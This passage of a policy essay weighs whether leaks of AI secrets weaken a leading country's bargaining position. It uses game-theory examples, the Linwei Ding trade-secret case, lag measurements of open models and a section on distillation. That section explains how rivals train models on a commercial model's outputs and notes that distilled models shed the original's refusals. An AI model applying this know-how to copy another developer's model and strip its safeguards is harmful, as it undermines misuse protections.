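Secrecy can also keep a leader from benefiting from its strength in negotiations. In 1903 Russian leaders made no real compromise over Korea or Manchuria despite repeated Japanese offers, largely because they believed that Japan would not dare to attack. Japan decided on war the following February. The Japanese government knew that its army was better than the Russians supposed. The political scientist James Fearon explains in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that Japan could not use this knowledge in bargaining, because Russia had no reason to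 believe a boast and revealing how Japan planned to win might have ruined the plan. A rival whose spies report accurately on the leader's strength may therefore accept terms that a less well-informed rival would refuse. But the leader gains little if the same reports teach the rival to copy the leader's technology, as Fuchs's did.

Control of scarce inputs, such as the uranium ore that Groves tried to buy up or the advanced chips that American export controls now restrict, keeps its bargaining value after a leak better than a secret does. Suppose a rival has 1,000 chips and steals a research idea that makes each of them twice as productive. Its chips now do the work that 2,000 did before, so it is better off than before if talks fail. But an offer of another 1,000 chips is worth at least as much to it as before the theft, because those chips would also do twice as much work. Even if returns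 diminish, so that the rival cares only about the proportion by which its compute grows, the offer still doubles its compute. The leader can also deliver inputs in instalments and stop if the rival cheats, which it can't do with a secret it has already shared.

Restraint means that the leader refrains from something it could do, such as building more weapons, deploying a dangerous system or using its lead to coerce others. Stimson's offer to halt bomb-making and impound the existing bombs was an offer of restraint. A spy cannot steal restraint, because it consists of decisions that the leader's government has not yet made. A leak can still change its bargaining value, because a rival that is close behind has less to fear from an unrestrained leader and may concede less in return for restraint. Pausing also becomes riskier for the leader, because the rival might use the pause to overtake it.

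### A worked example

In *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), John Nash analysed how two parties might share the benefits of working together. His solution is the agreement that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over their fallbacks. If they are dividing a fixed total and value every point equally, this gives the equal split of the joint gain described earlier.

The figures below are invented for illustration. A deal is worth 100 points in total, except in the last row, where it is worth 90.

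| Situation | Leader without a deal | Rival without a deal | Joint gain | Leader with a deal | Rival with a deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the leak | 50 | 10 | 40 | 70 | 30 |
| After the leak | 35 | 25 | 40 | 55 | 45 |
| After the leak, with a more dangerous race | 28 | 18 | 54 | 55 | 45 |
| After a leak that helps the rival without hurting the leader | 50 | 25 | 25 | 62.5 | 37.5 |
| After the leak, if the leader had meant to offer the secret | 35 | 25 | 30 | 50 | 40 |

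Before the leak, a 70–30 split leaves each side 20 points above its fallback, and the product of these gains is 400. A 75–25 or 65–35 split would give 25 times 15, or 375. After the leak, the same calculation gives a 55–45 split. The leader gets 15 points less, half because its own fallback fell and half because the rival's rose.

As in the simpler model, the leader still has good reason to agree. A deal is worth 20 points more to it than no deal, both before and after the leak, and 27 points more in the more dangerous race.

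The last two rows are less favourable to early engagement. When the leak helps the rival without hurting the leader, the two sides have less to gain from each other, and the joint gain falls from 40 to 25. When the secret was part of the offer, the leak also removes the 10 points that sharing it would have added. This case best fits the leakage objection, but both sides still do better with a deal.

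Experiments with real bargainers have not consistently supported Nash's solution or its competitors, so 55–45 is only one plausible split. In theory the side more afraid of risk gets less, so a leak that alarmed the leader could worsen its terms further. But the size of the joint gain does not depend on which rule divides it.

### When a leak would erase everything

*Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem* (Roth, 1977) considers only cases in which some mutual benefit is possible. In the example, that possibility disappears once the two fallbacks add up to 100. If the leader's fallback stayed at 50, the leak would have to raise the rival's from 10 to 50 without making the leader worse off. That is possible for a technology with mostly peaceful uses, which two countries can enjoy separately, but it is unlikely where they are competing for military advantage and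 much of what one gains the other loses. The joint gain would also disappear if 40 of the original 100 points had come from the leader giving the rival the secret, because the deal would be worth only 60 after the leak, the same as the original fallbacks combined.

The same reasoning applies when the fallback is war. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) uses a model in which fighting destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over. Suppose the stakes are worth 100 and war would destroy 20. A leader with a 75 per cent chance of winning can expect 60 from war, and its rival 20. If a leak cuts the leader's chance to 55 per cent, they can expect 44 and 36. Together they expect 80 from war in both cases, so peace leaves them 20 more to divide. A leak that changes only the odds of victory changes which peaceful deals both sides would accept, but it cannot eliminate all such deals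 as long as war destroys some of the stakes.

Even a deal that both sides prefer to fighting may be worthless if nobody can enforce it. Fearon compares this situation to two gunslingers who each prefer peace to an open gunfight but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Repeated encounters don't help, because a dead gunslinger cannot punish the one who shot him. Powell shows that this problem makes bargaining fail when the advantage of striking first is large compared with the losses from fighting. Aschenbrenner's fear of breakout is a fear of this problem. A leak can make it worse by helping the rival prepare a breakout in secret, or ease it by making the leader less able to win with a sudden move of its own.

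### Offering a secret as a signal

A recipient can learn something about the giver even from a gift that is worthless to it, but it learns little from words alone. In one of Fearon's models, a state can send any message about how willing it is to fight without giving anything up. The message changes neither the other state's demand nor the risk of war, because a bluffing state could send the same one.

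A costly signal avoids this problem because a hostile state would not send it. Andrew Kydd developed the idea for relations between distrustful states, first in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd, 2000) and then in his book *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005). His central result is that trustworthy players can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks to cooperate.

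Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, give a simple version with numbers. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. A benign player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if it defects while the other cooperates. For a hostile player, these two payoffs are reversed. Either type gets 0 if both defect and loses 1 if it cooperates alone. Neither player knows the other's type, and they play twice, with smaller stakes in the first round.

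Suppose each player thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the other is benign. A hostile player could cooperate in the first round to win the other's trust and then exploit it in the second. This would gain the hostile player 0.4 points on average, from a 20 per cent chance of winning 2. But cooperating in the first round loses it 1 point at full stakes, whatever the other player does, so the trick leaves it worse off on average if the first-round stakes are more than 40 per cent of the second-round stakes.

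A benign player also takes a risk by cooperating in the first round. At full stakes it gains 1 point if the other player is benign and loses 1 if the other is hostile, an average loss of 0.6. It can also expect 0.4 points from cooperating with a benign partner in the second round, so the risk is worth taking if first-round stakes are no more than about 67 per cent of full stakes. Between 40 and 67 per cent, only benign players cooperate in the first round, so the other player can tell that they are benign.

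A leader who knows that a secret has already leaked gives up almost nothing by offering it. The offer resembles a first round with tiny stakes, and a hostile leader could make the same offer to look friendly. A leader who believes that the secret is still safe gives up, by offering it, an advantage that a hostile leader would want to exploit. The signal depends on what the leader believes, even if the belief is wrong. Suppose Stalin had Fuchs's reports and knew that Washington had not discovered the theft. His scientists would have learned little about implosion from an American offer of the same design, but he would have learned a good deal about American intentions.

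The rival has to judge what the leader believes, and it may judge wrongly. If Stalin had guessed that Roosevelt knew of the spying, he might have discounted news of the project from Roosevelt as something the president could no longer hide. Offering a design would have been a stronger signal, but a dangerous one if the secret was still safe. Neither Bohr nor Stimson proposed it.

Restraint is a better signal than sharing secrets because a leak does not reduce the sacrifice it requires. Kydd's main historical example is Mikhail Gorbachev, who took a series of largely unilateral steps to withdraw Soviet power from Europe in the late 1980s and eventually persuaded even very suspicious Americans that the Soviet Union was no longer expansionist. Those steps would have required the same sacrifice, and been just as persuasive, even if American spies had known every detail of the Soviet army.

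A leak can still damage this kind of signalling if the victim discovers the theft and trusts the rival less. In the example, cutting the estimated chance that the other player is benign from 20 to 10 per cent narrows the useful range of first-round stakes from 40–67 per cent to 20–25 per cent. Benign players can still identify each other, but they must start with smaller steps and have much less room for error. A theft probably should not reduce trust this much. A frightened state with no wish to attack anyone would also want to know what its rival was building, so espionage is weak evidence of hostility. Many American legislators drew a harsher conclusion after the Canadian spy ring became public.

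Sceptics known as offensive realists argue that useful signals hardly ever exist, because a gesture safe enough for a benign state to make is also safe enough for a hostile one to fake. Kydd's model contradicts this for perfectly rational players, and Yoder and Haynes tested the model on people in a laboratory. Benign players identified each other best at intermediate stakes, as the model predicts, but the effect was much weaker than predicted. Players remained uncertain even after the most credible signals, and benign pairs often failed to cooperate. Low initial trust made cooperation considerably harder, whereas in the model a smaller first step should have solved the problem. Governments, unlike laboratory players, have diplomats and spies and can study a rival for years, but the results are still a reason to doubt that one generous offer in 1944 would have been enough.

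The other side may also be hostile. Kydd thinks the early Cold War set a security-minded and initially trusting United States against a Soviet Union that was suspicious and possibly expansionist. Talks can then clarify the conflict without settling it. Powell points out that Britain became more certain of Hitler's aims in 1939 and fought because it could not accept them. Even so, a leader loses less by learning this from a small test of cooperation than after a large concession.

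### Selling the advantage before it expires

A rival with good spies can wait to steal a leader's algorithms and model weights instead of making concessions for them in early talks. Supporters of early talks argue that a leader whose advantage will not last should trade it while it still has value, but this is sound advice only if the rival has no other way to get the technology.

Suppose a secret is worth 1 point a month to the rival over the next two years. A rival with no other way to get it would concede up to 24 points for it. If the rival expects to steal the secret in six months, it will concede no more than 6, because a deal would only give it the secret six months sooner. If it thinks it has an even chance of stealing the secret in six months and will otherwise never get it, it will concede up to 15. The most it will concede therefore depends on how confident it is in its own spies.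 If an American official says publicly that the laboratories cannot keep their secrets, and Beijing believes him, Beijing may offer less for them.

Small concessions from the rival may still be worth accepting, since the leader gives up only six months of exclusive use. But a deal makes sense for both sides only if early access helps the rival more than it hurts the leader. In a military competition, the harm to the leader is likely to be about as large as the benefit to the rival. If, as Aschenbrenner expects, a few months could decide the outcome, the rival would concede a great deal for early access, but the leader would be foolish to grant it.

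The argument for trading early is stronger for the lead itself. Suppose the talks concern two years, each worth 100 points if the two sides agree, and both expect the leak at the end of the first. If they make no deal in the first year, the leader gets 50 and the rival 10. In the second year they bargain with the fallbacks in the second row of the table and get 55 and 45, which brings the leader's total to 105 points and the rival's to 55.

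If the leader and the rival agree at the start, they gain the 40 points they would have lost in the first year. Splitting those points equally brings their two-year totals to 125 for the leader and 75 for the rival. The leader cannot get 70 points in each year, or 140 in total, because that would leave the rival with 60 when it could get 75 by bargaining again after the leak. A rival that expects the leak will demand terms that allow for it.

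The leader gains 20 points by starting a year early because both sides avoid a year without an agreement. It can do little to preserve today's better terms against a change that both sides can foresee. Avoiding a year without a deal is a better reason for early talks than selling secrets before they lose their value, because it would still apply if the secrets had already leaked. With the weaker fallbacks in both years, the leader would still get 55 points a year with a deal, compared with 35 without one.

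### Holding a rising rival to its promises

Suppose the rival signed an agreement giving the leader 70 and itself 30 in both years. Once the leak had raised the rival's fallback to 25, it could threaten to abandon the agreement unless it got 45. Fearon calls this a commitment problem. Both sides might prefer a deal to conflict and still fail to reach one, because one side would later have a reason to break it and no higher authority could stop that side.

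Distrust of this kind can arise even when neither side misjudges the other's intentions. In 1914 German leaders feared that growing Russian military power would let Russia press harder against Austria-Hungary in the Balkans. Russia could have promised to hold back, but once it was stronger it would have had a strong incentive to press anyway. Fearon thinks such a promise was so obviously unenforceable that it was not worth proposing. He claims only that this problem made Germany more willing to risk a war, not that it caused the First World War by itself.

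Powell works out when the problem is severe enough to prevent a deal. If the fallbacks in the worked example are what each side could secure by acting at once, for example by attacking or by racing at full speed, the leader can secure 50 today. If it waits and the leak raises the rival's fallback to 25, the rival cannot convincingly promise to accept less than 25 in future. The rival can still promise the leader up to 75, so the leader has good reason to wait and bargain.

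If the stolen material would raise the rival's fallback from 10 to 60 in a single step, the rival can convincingly promise at most 40, and the leader does better by acting while it can still secure 50. Powell's general rule is that bargaining fails when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than the joint gain. Here the shift is 50 points and the joint gain is 40. The rule assumes that both sides care almost as much about the future as about the present.

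This is a more serious objection to early engagement than the claim that a leak leaves the leader with nothing to offer. In that case the rival refuses to make concessions, whereas here it might promise them but be unable to convince anyone that it would keep its promise. Signals of good intentions do not fully solve the problem, because even a benign rival would have a reason to ask for more once it was stronger. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to AI and concludes that commitment problems in particular create a significant risk of a pre-emptive war as one state approaches superintelligence. A theft that suddenly put the rival within reach of superintelligence could cause the kind of jump that Powell's rule describes. The theft of one ordinary model would more probably cause a shift of the size in the worked example.

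Fearon notes that a rising state may benefit from limiting the sources of its own strength, because that removes the other side's reason to attack while it still can. In classical European diplomacy, states that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make compensating gains for this reason. A rival could similarly accept a cap on its weapons or computing power in return for the leader's restraint. If the leader can check compliance, such a cap does more than a promise not to use a future advantage, because it prevents the advantage from arising.

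Conceding in small steps can also help. Powell describes a later model of Fearon's in which two states bargain over territory that brings military strength. As long as each piece changes the odds of winning only slightly, they never fight. Bargaining can break down when one concession, such as a mountain pass, changes the odds abruptly. Giving away the design of a decisive weapon resembles giving away the pass, while shipping ore or chips a little at a time is closer to giving up ordinary ground. This does little to reassure the state that has to keep conceding. In 1939 Finland refused to cede tiny islands to Stalin partly because it believed he would use them to press for more.

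A rival's willingness to hold talks is not strong evidence that it will keep its word. Monteiro and Debs observe in *An Economic Theory of War* (2018) that in Fearon's and Powell's models, a rising state wants to preserve peace because its relative power grows in the meantime. A rising rival may therefore welcome talks to gain time. They add that the models do not fit every case, since Germany and Japan were weak and rising when they went to war in the Second World War.

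The effect of a leak depends on which side is rising, and that can change. In 1944 the United States was about to become much stronger, so the harder promise to believe was an American promise not to exploit the bomb. Bohr wanted to approach Stalin before that happened. A leak at that stage reduced the coming American advantage and gave the Soviets less reason for alarm. By September 1945 the Americans had the bomb and the Soviet Union was catching up. The stolen designs then sped up the Soviet rise and made Soviet promises harder to rely on.

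An American AI lead of seven months, the figure in Yusuf Mahmood's testimony, could be growing or shrinking, so its size alone does not show which side is rising. If the lead is growing, Chinese negotiators have more reason to worry about American promises, and a leak may ease that worry by slowing the change. If it is shrinking, American negotiators have more reason to worry about Chinese promises, and a leak makes the problem worse.

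## How AI research ideas reach rival laboratories

Research ideas seem to be the hardest secrets to keep, because they can spread through a published paper, an engineer's memory or the news that an experiment worked. The first premise of the leakage objection is that the rival has the leader's secrets or soon will. If that is true of anything in AI, it should be true of ideas.

### Papers, open models and people

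Much of what AI laboratories know was never secret. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, and in 2022 DeepMind published the Chinchilla scaling laws. American and Chinese laboratories therefore started from the same published methods. The leading American companies have since become more guarded. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 described what the model could do but left out its size, training data and training method, so it gave rivals little help in building a similar one.

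A developer who releases a model's weights also reveals its architecture, the arrangement and size of its layers, because nobody could run the model without it. The weights do not include the training data or the failed experiments that led to the final design. A rival learns much more if the developer also publishes a detailed paper.

Researchers also carry ideas to rivals when they change jobs. California law voids most agreements that forbid employees to join a competitor, so researchers there change firms easily. They are not allowed to take documents with them, but they remember what worked. Some people move between American and Chinese companies. The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* describes the career of Lu Qi, a Microsoft executive whom the Chinese search company Baidu recruited in 2017 to oversee its AI work. He left a year later and went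 on to run a start-up programme in China.

Such moves may matter less in future. In December 2026, 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, reported that more than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degrees in China, and that a growing number stay there to work. Researchers who never worked in an American laboratory have no secrets to bring back from one, but they help Chinese laboratories make their own discoveries.

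### Rediscovery after a public success

When a company launches a product, it also shows its rivals that such a product can be built, which lets them stop working on approaches that lead nowhere. After Hiroshima, every physicist knew that an atomic bomb would work, but the Manhattan Project had to commit to building one without knowing that.

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before answering. The company said it had used reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers, but it did not publish the details and hid the model's full reasoning from users. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model with open weights. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, which compares models on a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, calls R1 the first really capable open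 reasoning model, though it did not fully catch up. By comparison, open models had needed more than a year to match GPT-4. DeepSeek may also have learned from the outputs of American models, but a competent team that knew the result was possible could have done much of this without stealing anything.

### The Linwei Ding case

The best-documented insider theft was by Linwei Ding, who joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, he began copying confidential files to a personal cloud account in May 2022 and continued for about a year. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he left Google, he downloaded the files to his own computer. Prosecutors alleged that he had taken more than 1,000 files, and they presented more than 2,000 pages at his trial.

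The files described the hardware and software Google uses to train its models: its own AI chips, the software they communicate through, and the software that makes thousands of them work as one supercomputer. According to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026), some of the chip blueprints were meant to give Google an edge over Amazon and Microsoft. Documents like these could help a rival get more out of its compute, but would not give it a trained model.

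Ding was planning a business in China while still at Google. In 2023 he founded a company, Shanghai Zhisuan. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes one of its documents on Google's platform: "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". According to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial*, he also told investors that he was one of ten people in the world who could replicate Google's AI supercomputing products. He was offering them his own skill as well as the contents of the files.

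In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted former Google engineer Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions on 20 August. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes him as saying that the trial gave no indication that any of Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, or that Ding intended to provide secrets to anyone in it. Chhabria let the trade-secret convictions stand and on 1 September sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison.

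Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reported in October that the Justice Department was appealing against the loss of the espionage counts, and MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reported that Ding was appealing against his conviction. On 19 October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan and four other Chinese firms. One of them, MiraclePlus, which grew out of Lu Qi's start-up programme, denied investing in Zhisuan. China's commerce ministry said the country's achievements in AI had nothing to do with stolen trade secrets.

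The case is incomplete evidence for the leakage objection because it does not show what happened to the files after Ding took them. Before his trial, he argued that he never managed to disclose the secrets, according to Courthouse News. Prosecutors did not need to prove that he had, because stealing the files was already a crime. The convictions therefore establish that a Google employee took valuable engineering secrets and hoped to profit from them in China, but not that a leading Chinese laboratory or the Chinese government received them.

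### How far behind the followers are

Court cases reveal only detected thefts, so people who think American secrets are leaking often point instead to how quickly other laboratories match American models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, measured this lag for open-weight models in general. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured it for hacking skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). An October entry in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* covers the same skills.

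| Source | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best open models with the frontier, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | Best open models with the frontier, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI | Open models released from January to September 2025, on cyber tasks | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | Two open models of 2026, on cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | The best open model in October 2026, on cyber tasks | 6 to 7 months |
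| 80,000 Hours | Chinese with American models, on dozens of tests | 6.5 months |

Epoch AI's measure uses its Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, its researchers took the best open model released by then and found the latest date on which the leading model of the time was not significantly better. The lag for each day is the time since that date, and they averaged these lags. Because the scores are uncertain, they recalculated them many times from random resamples of the benchmark results, and counted the open model as level with the leading model if it scored higher in at least 5 per cent of the resamples.

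This is a lenient test. When Epoch AI required the open model to score higher outright, the average lag rose from four months to six. Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6, ahead of GPT-5 from August 2025 (150) but behind Google's Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025 (about 153).

AISI gave the models 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, and also tested them on a simulated company network where a complete attack takes 32 steps. It estimates that the whole attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. On the short tasks, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months before it. On the network, it got as far as a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek's V4-Pro did worse on the network than a model released seven months earlier that had not been at the frontier, so "4 to 7 months" understates V4-Pro's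 lag. AISI warns that its results do not extend to other capabilities, and that open models may not be able to repeat the large jumps in hacking skill that two American models made in April 2026.

The 80,000 Hours comparison between countries is the most relevant to bargaining between Washington and Beijing. The lag between open and closed models is only a rough substitute, because Alibaba keeps some of its models closed and Google and OpenAI have released some open ones. Still, the best open models of 2026 have mostly been Chinese, and the estimates are close together.

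### Why a short lag does not prove leakage

A laboratory can match a six-month-old model by stealing the ideas behind it, reading about them, developing them independently or imitating the model's outputs. The measurements show how long this took, but not how the laboratory did it.

Some of the apparent closeness may also come from the tests. Developers can tune a model to well-known public benchmarks, which raises its score more than its usefulness. *How far behind are open models* compared public benchmarks with private ones and found that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also notes that testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, which may serve them in a degraded form and so make the gap look larger. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, think that the newest Chinese models can actually do many of the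 coding tasks that made Anthropic rich. But one of those models, Kimi K3, was far behind the leading American models on a hard test of exploiting flaws in the Chrome browser, run by the British and American governments' testing institutes, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

Epoch AI adds that closed laboratories do not always release their best models, so its figures compare open models with what American companies have released. A lag in months also does not show the size of the gap in capability. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) calculated that in June 2026 GLM-5.2 scored 51 points on a widely used index, matching a model only 3.4 months older. The best closed model already had 60 points.

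A laboratory also needs less compute to match a rival's existing capability level than the rival needed to reach it first. The Technical Governance Team at MIRI, a non-profit that studies the risks of superintelligence, estimates in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) that the compute needed to reach an already achieved level falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. The estimate comes from a line drawn through the models of 2023 to 2025 that got the most capability from their training compute. At that rate, a laboratory that waits six months can match today's level with between a quarter and an eighth of the compute. A standard earlier estimate, for 2012 to 2023, was a factor of about 3 each year, which would still save the follower about 40 per cent over six months.

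In Epoch AI's table, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scores within two points of GPT-5, which came out less than six months earlier. Kimi K2.5 used about an eleventh of the training compute, although Epoch AI marks its compute figure for GPT-5 as speculative.

MIRI's range is probably too high for some purposes. Critics of the post on LessWrong objected that developers of later models are more likely to have tuned them to the benchmarks. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three other estimates, all near a factor of 3 or 4 a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that changing some of the statistical assumptions could change such estimates by almost a factor of ten, and that much of the progress may come from better training data instead of new algorithms.

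Even an exact figure for the cost of catching up could not separate theft from ordinary learning, because leaked and published ideas would lower that cost in the same way. A lower cost does make a short lag weaker evidence of theft. 80,000 Hours reports an estimate that compute alone would put Chinese laboratories about 13 months behind. It attributes much of the difference between that estimate and their shorter actual lag to distillation, so stolen research may account for little of it.

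A copied bomb design, deciphered cables and spies' confessions proved that the Soviet Union had stolen American atomic secrets. Comparable evidence that an AI training method had leaked would be a Chinese model built with an unusual technique that an American laboratory had used but never disclosed. No one has publicly reported finding such a model.

### Ideas that leave China

Most leading Chinese companies release their best models for anyone to download, and some also publish their methods. In a 2024 paper on mathematical reasoning, DeepSeek's researchers described GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that takes less computation. They used it to train R1, and in 2025 the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle used GRPO for one of its models. American companies also build products directly on Chinese models.

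Chinese laboratories have had to work with fewer chips, so much of what they publish is about getting more from each one. American laboratories can apply the same methods to far more chips, so a technique that makes every chip 10 per cent more productive gives them a larger gain in computing power than it gives the Chinese laboratories.

The leading country will misjudge its bargaining position if it considers only its own leaks. The United States could lose useful AI research if Beijing told its companies to stop publishing, so Beijing has something to bargain with in any talks about openness. By contrast, the Soviet Union published nothing about its bomb project in 1945, and American weapon designers had little to learn from it.

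### The skill that documents leave out

Even a complete set of stolen documents may not be enough to reproduce a technology, because documents leave out tacit knowledge, such as how to judge whether an odd result matters. Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi interviewed designers at the American nuclear weapons laboratories for *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). The designers described a craft that newcomers learned over years of working beside experienced colleagues, because neither theory nor computer programs could settle every question about a design. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that the skill could disappear if the laboratories stopped designing and testing, and that a later generation would then have to partly reinvent the bomb.

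Their historical evidence was that copying the atomic bomb took a long time. The Manhattan Project took about three years. The Soviet Union needed four years after Hiroshima, even with Fuchs's description of the bomb. Britain needed more than five years from its 1947 decision to its first test, although some of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos. These comparisons do not isolate the effect of tacit knowledge, because the Soviet project also lacked uranium and Britain was short of money.

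Training a large AI model takes similar skill. Engineers have to notice when a run is going wrong, guess why, and decide whether a trick that worked on a small model will still work on one a hundred times larger. This would explain why Ding offered investors himself as well as Google's platform. A company that received only the files would have had to learn how to use them on different chips, without Google's engineers to ask.

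The need for hands-on skill is probably a smaller obstacle for AI than it was for nuclear bombs. A team with a weapon's design must still cast metal and shape explosives, while a copied program runs exactly as the original did on compatible machines. An AI laboratory can also test an idea on a small model within days. The Chinese laboratories that would receive a stolen idea already train models only months behind the best, so their engineers have most of the skill they need. Aschenbrenner's claim that the recipe could be explained in a one-hour call is plausible for a listener like DeepSeek but implausible for a new company like Zhisuan.

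A rival needs little tacit knowledge to use a short algorithmic insight that its experts would understand at once. It needs more to run very large clusters of chips, and a laboratory without such clusters cannot gain that knowledge through practice. If better data accounts for much of recent progress, as Epoch AI suspects, a large part of the advantage lies in years of collecting and cleaning examples. A visitor could not obtain the results of that work through conversation, though an insider could copy the finished data.

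### How much of the first premise survives

Published ideas fully satisfy the first premise, but they don't support the objection, because an American negotiator could never have traded them. The phrase "or soon will" fairly describes the ideas behind models already on sale. Rivals reach a similar level within about four to seven months on most measurements, whether or not they use the same methods.

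The premise that ideas leak to rivals is weakest for recent discoveries that laboratories have kept secret. In the clearest public case of theft, Ding took files about Google's supercomputers. Public evidence can't rule out better-hidden thefts. If a spy like Theodore Hall were working in an American laboratory today, Epoch AI's index couldn't distinguish the results of his spying from the work of a talented Chinese team.

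If every American idea reached China after six months, the United States would still hold about six months' worth of newer ideas for as long as its laboratories kept making discoveries. The design of the plutonium bomb, by contrast, was a single secret, and its loss was permanent. Ideas that stay secret for only six months would be only a modest asset in negotiations. But to leave the United States with nothing new to offer, Beijing would need a lasting source inside the laboratories, as Moscow had at Los Alamos, who could pass on each discovery as researchers made it.

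## Copying a model's abilities by distillation

A rival laboratory can distil a model that OpenAI sells to the public by training its own model on that model's answers, without a spy inside OpenAI. American officials accuse Chinese companies of doing this on a very large scale, which supports the first premise of the leakage objection. But a company that distils a model has to keep getting answers from it, and the model's owner has some control over who gets them.

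### How one model learns from another

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and then one token is drawn. Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean of Google introduced the classic form of distillation in 2015. A developer trains a "student" model to reproduce the probabilities of a stronger "teacher", adjusting the student's weights to reduce a measure of error called the loss. For a single step the loss is

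*L* = −Σ *p*(*w*) ln *q*(*w*)

Here *w* is a possible next token, *p*(*w*) is the teacher's probability for it, *q*(*w*) is the student's, ln is the natural logarithm, and Σ is the sum over the whole vocabulary. The loss is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's.

Suppose the text so far is "She opened the", and the teacher gives probabilities of 70 per cent to "door", 20 to "window" and 10 to "letter". A student that gives them 50, 30 and 20 per cent has a loss of 0.89. If it matched the teacher, its loss would be 0.80, the lowest possible. Hinton and his colleagues also flattened both sets of probabilities, using an adjustable setting called the temperature, so that the less likely answers counted for more. They added a second loss for the known correct answer.

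Customers of a commercial model usually see only its text. The distiller then has only the token *s* that the teacher wrote, without the teacher's probabilities, and the loss becomes −ln *q*(*s*). In the example, the loss is 0.69 if the teacher wrote "door", 1.20 for "window" and 1.61 for "letter". The teacher writes these words 70, 20 and 10 per cent of the time, so the average loss over many samples is again 0.89. Text alone therefore trains the student towards the same target, but the distiller needs many more answers because each one carries less information.

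Helen Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and sat on OpenAI's board until 2023, explained in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026) that distillation now commonly means this second method, a way of producing training data. Distillers can also have the teacher grade the student's answers and use the grades as rewards in reinforcement learning. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek of using Claude, Anthropic's model, this way.

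The student can pick up whatever abilities show in the teacher's answers, such as how to break a coding task into steps. The distiller does not get the teacher's weights, architecture or training methods, and learns little about subjects it never asked about. Toner told the senators that a company cannot steal a whole model by distillation and can use distillation only as one part of a longer training process. The distiller still needs a capable model to start from, chips to train it on and engineers who can use the new data.

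OpenAI and Anthropic both warn that distilled models often lack the original model's safeguards against misuse, such as making biological weapons. Someone distilling a model has little reason to collect its refusals, so the new model is trained on few of them.

### The accusations of 2026

OpenAI and its partner Microsoft began investigating DeepSeek soon after it released R1 in January 2025. On 12 February 2026 OpenAI sent the House select committee on China a memo, which Mahmood cites as *Updated Stakes for American-Led, Democratic AI*. According to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026), OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American laboratories and linked some of the activity to accounts associated with DeepSeek employees.

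Anthropic published a more detailed account eleven days later. It alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000, less than 1 per cent of the total, to DeepSeek, the best known of the three.

Anthropic said it had identified the companies with high confidence, partly because data attached to the requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It did not publish the underlying records. Toner, who does not work for any of the accusers, judged that there was strong evidence that Chinese companies distil American models. TechInformed reported at the time that none of the three companies had publicly responded to the allegations.

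The White House took up the accusation on 23 April, when Michael Kratsios, director of its Office of Science and Technology Policy, signed memorandum NSTM-4. In it he told federal agencies that foreign entities, based mainly in China, were running deliberate, industrial-scale distillation campaigns. He promised to share information with American companies, help them coordinate their defences and explore ways to hold the foreign actors accountable. He named no companies (Defense One, 2026).

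Kratsios also conceded that distilled models do not match the full performance of the originals, though they can look comparable on selected benchmarks at much lower cost, according to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*. So even by the government's account, China had obtained something less than the American models. His concession is consistent with the finding that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models.

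In a June memorandum, the president directed the defence secretary and the head of the National Security Agency to help companies protect their models from theft and copying, according to Government Executive (2026). The government's charges became more specific in July, when the administration accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable model, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

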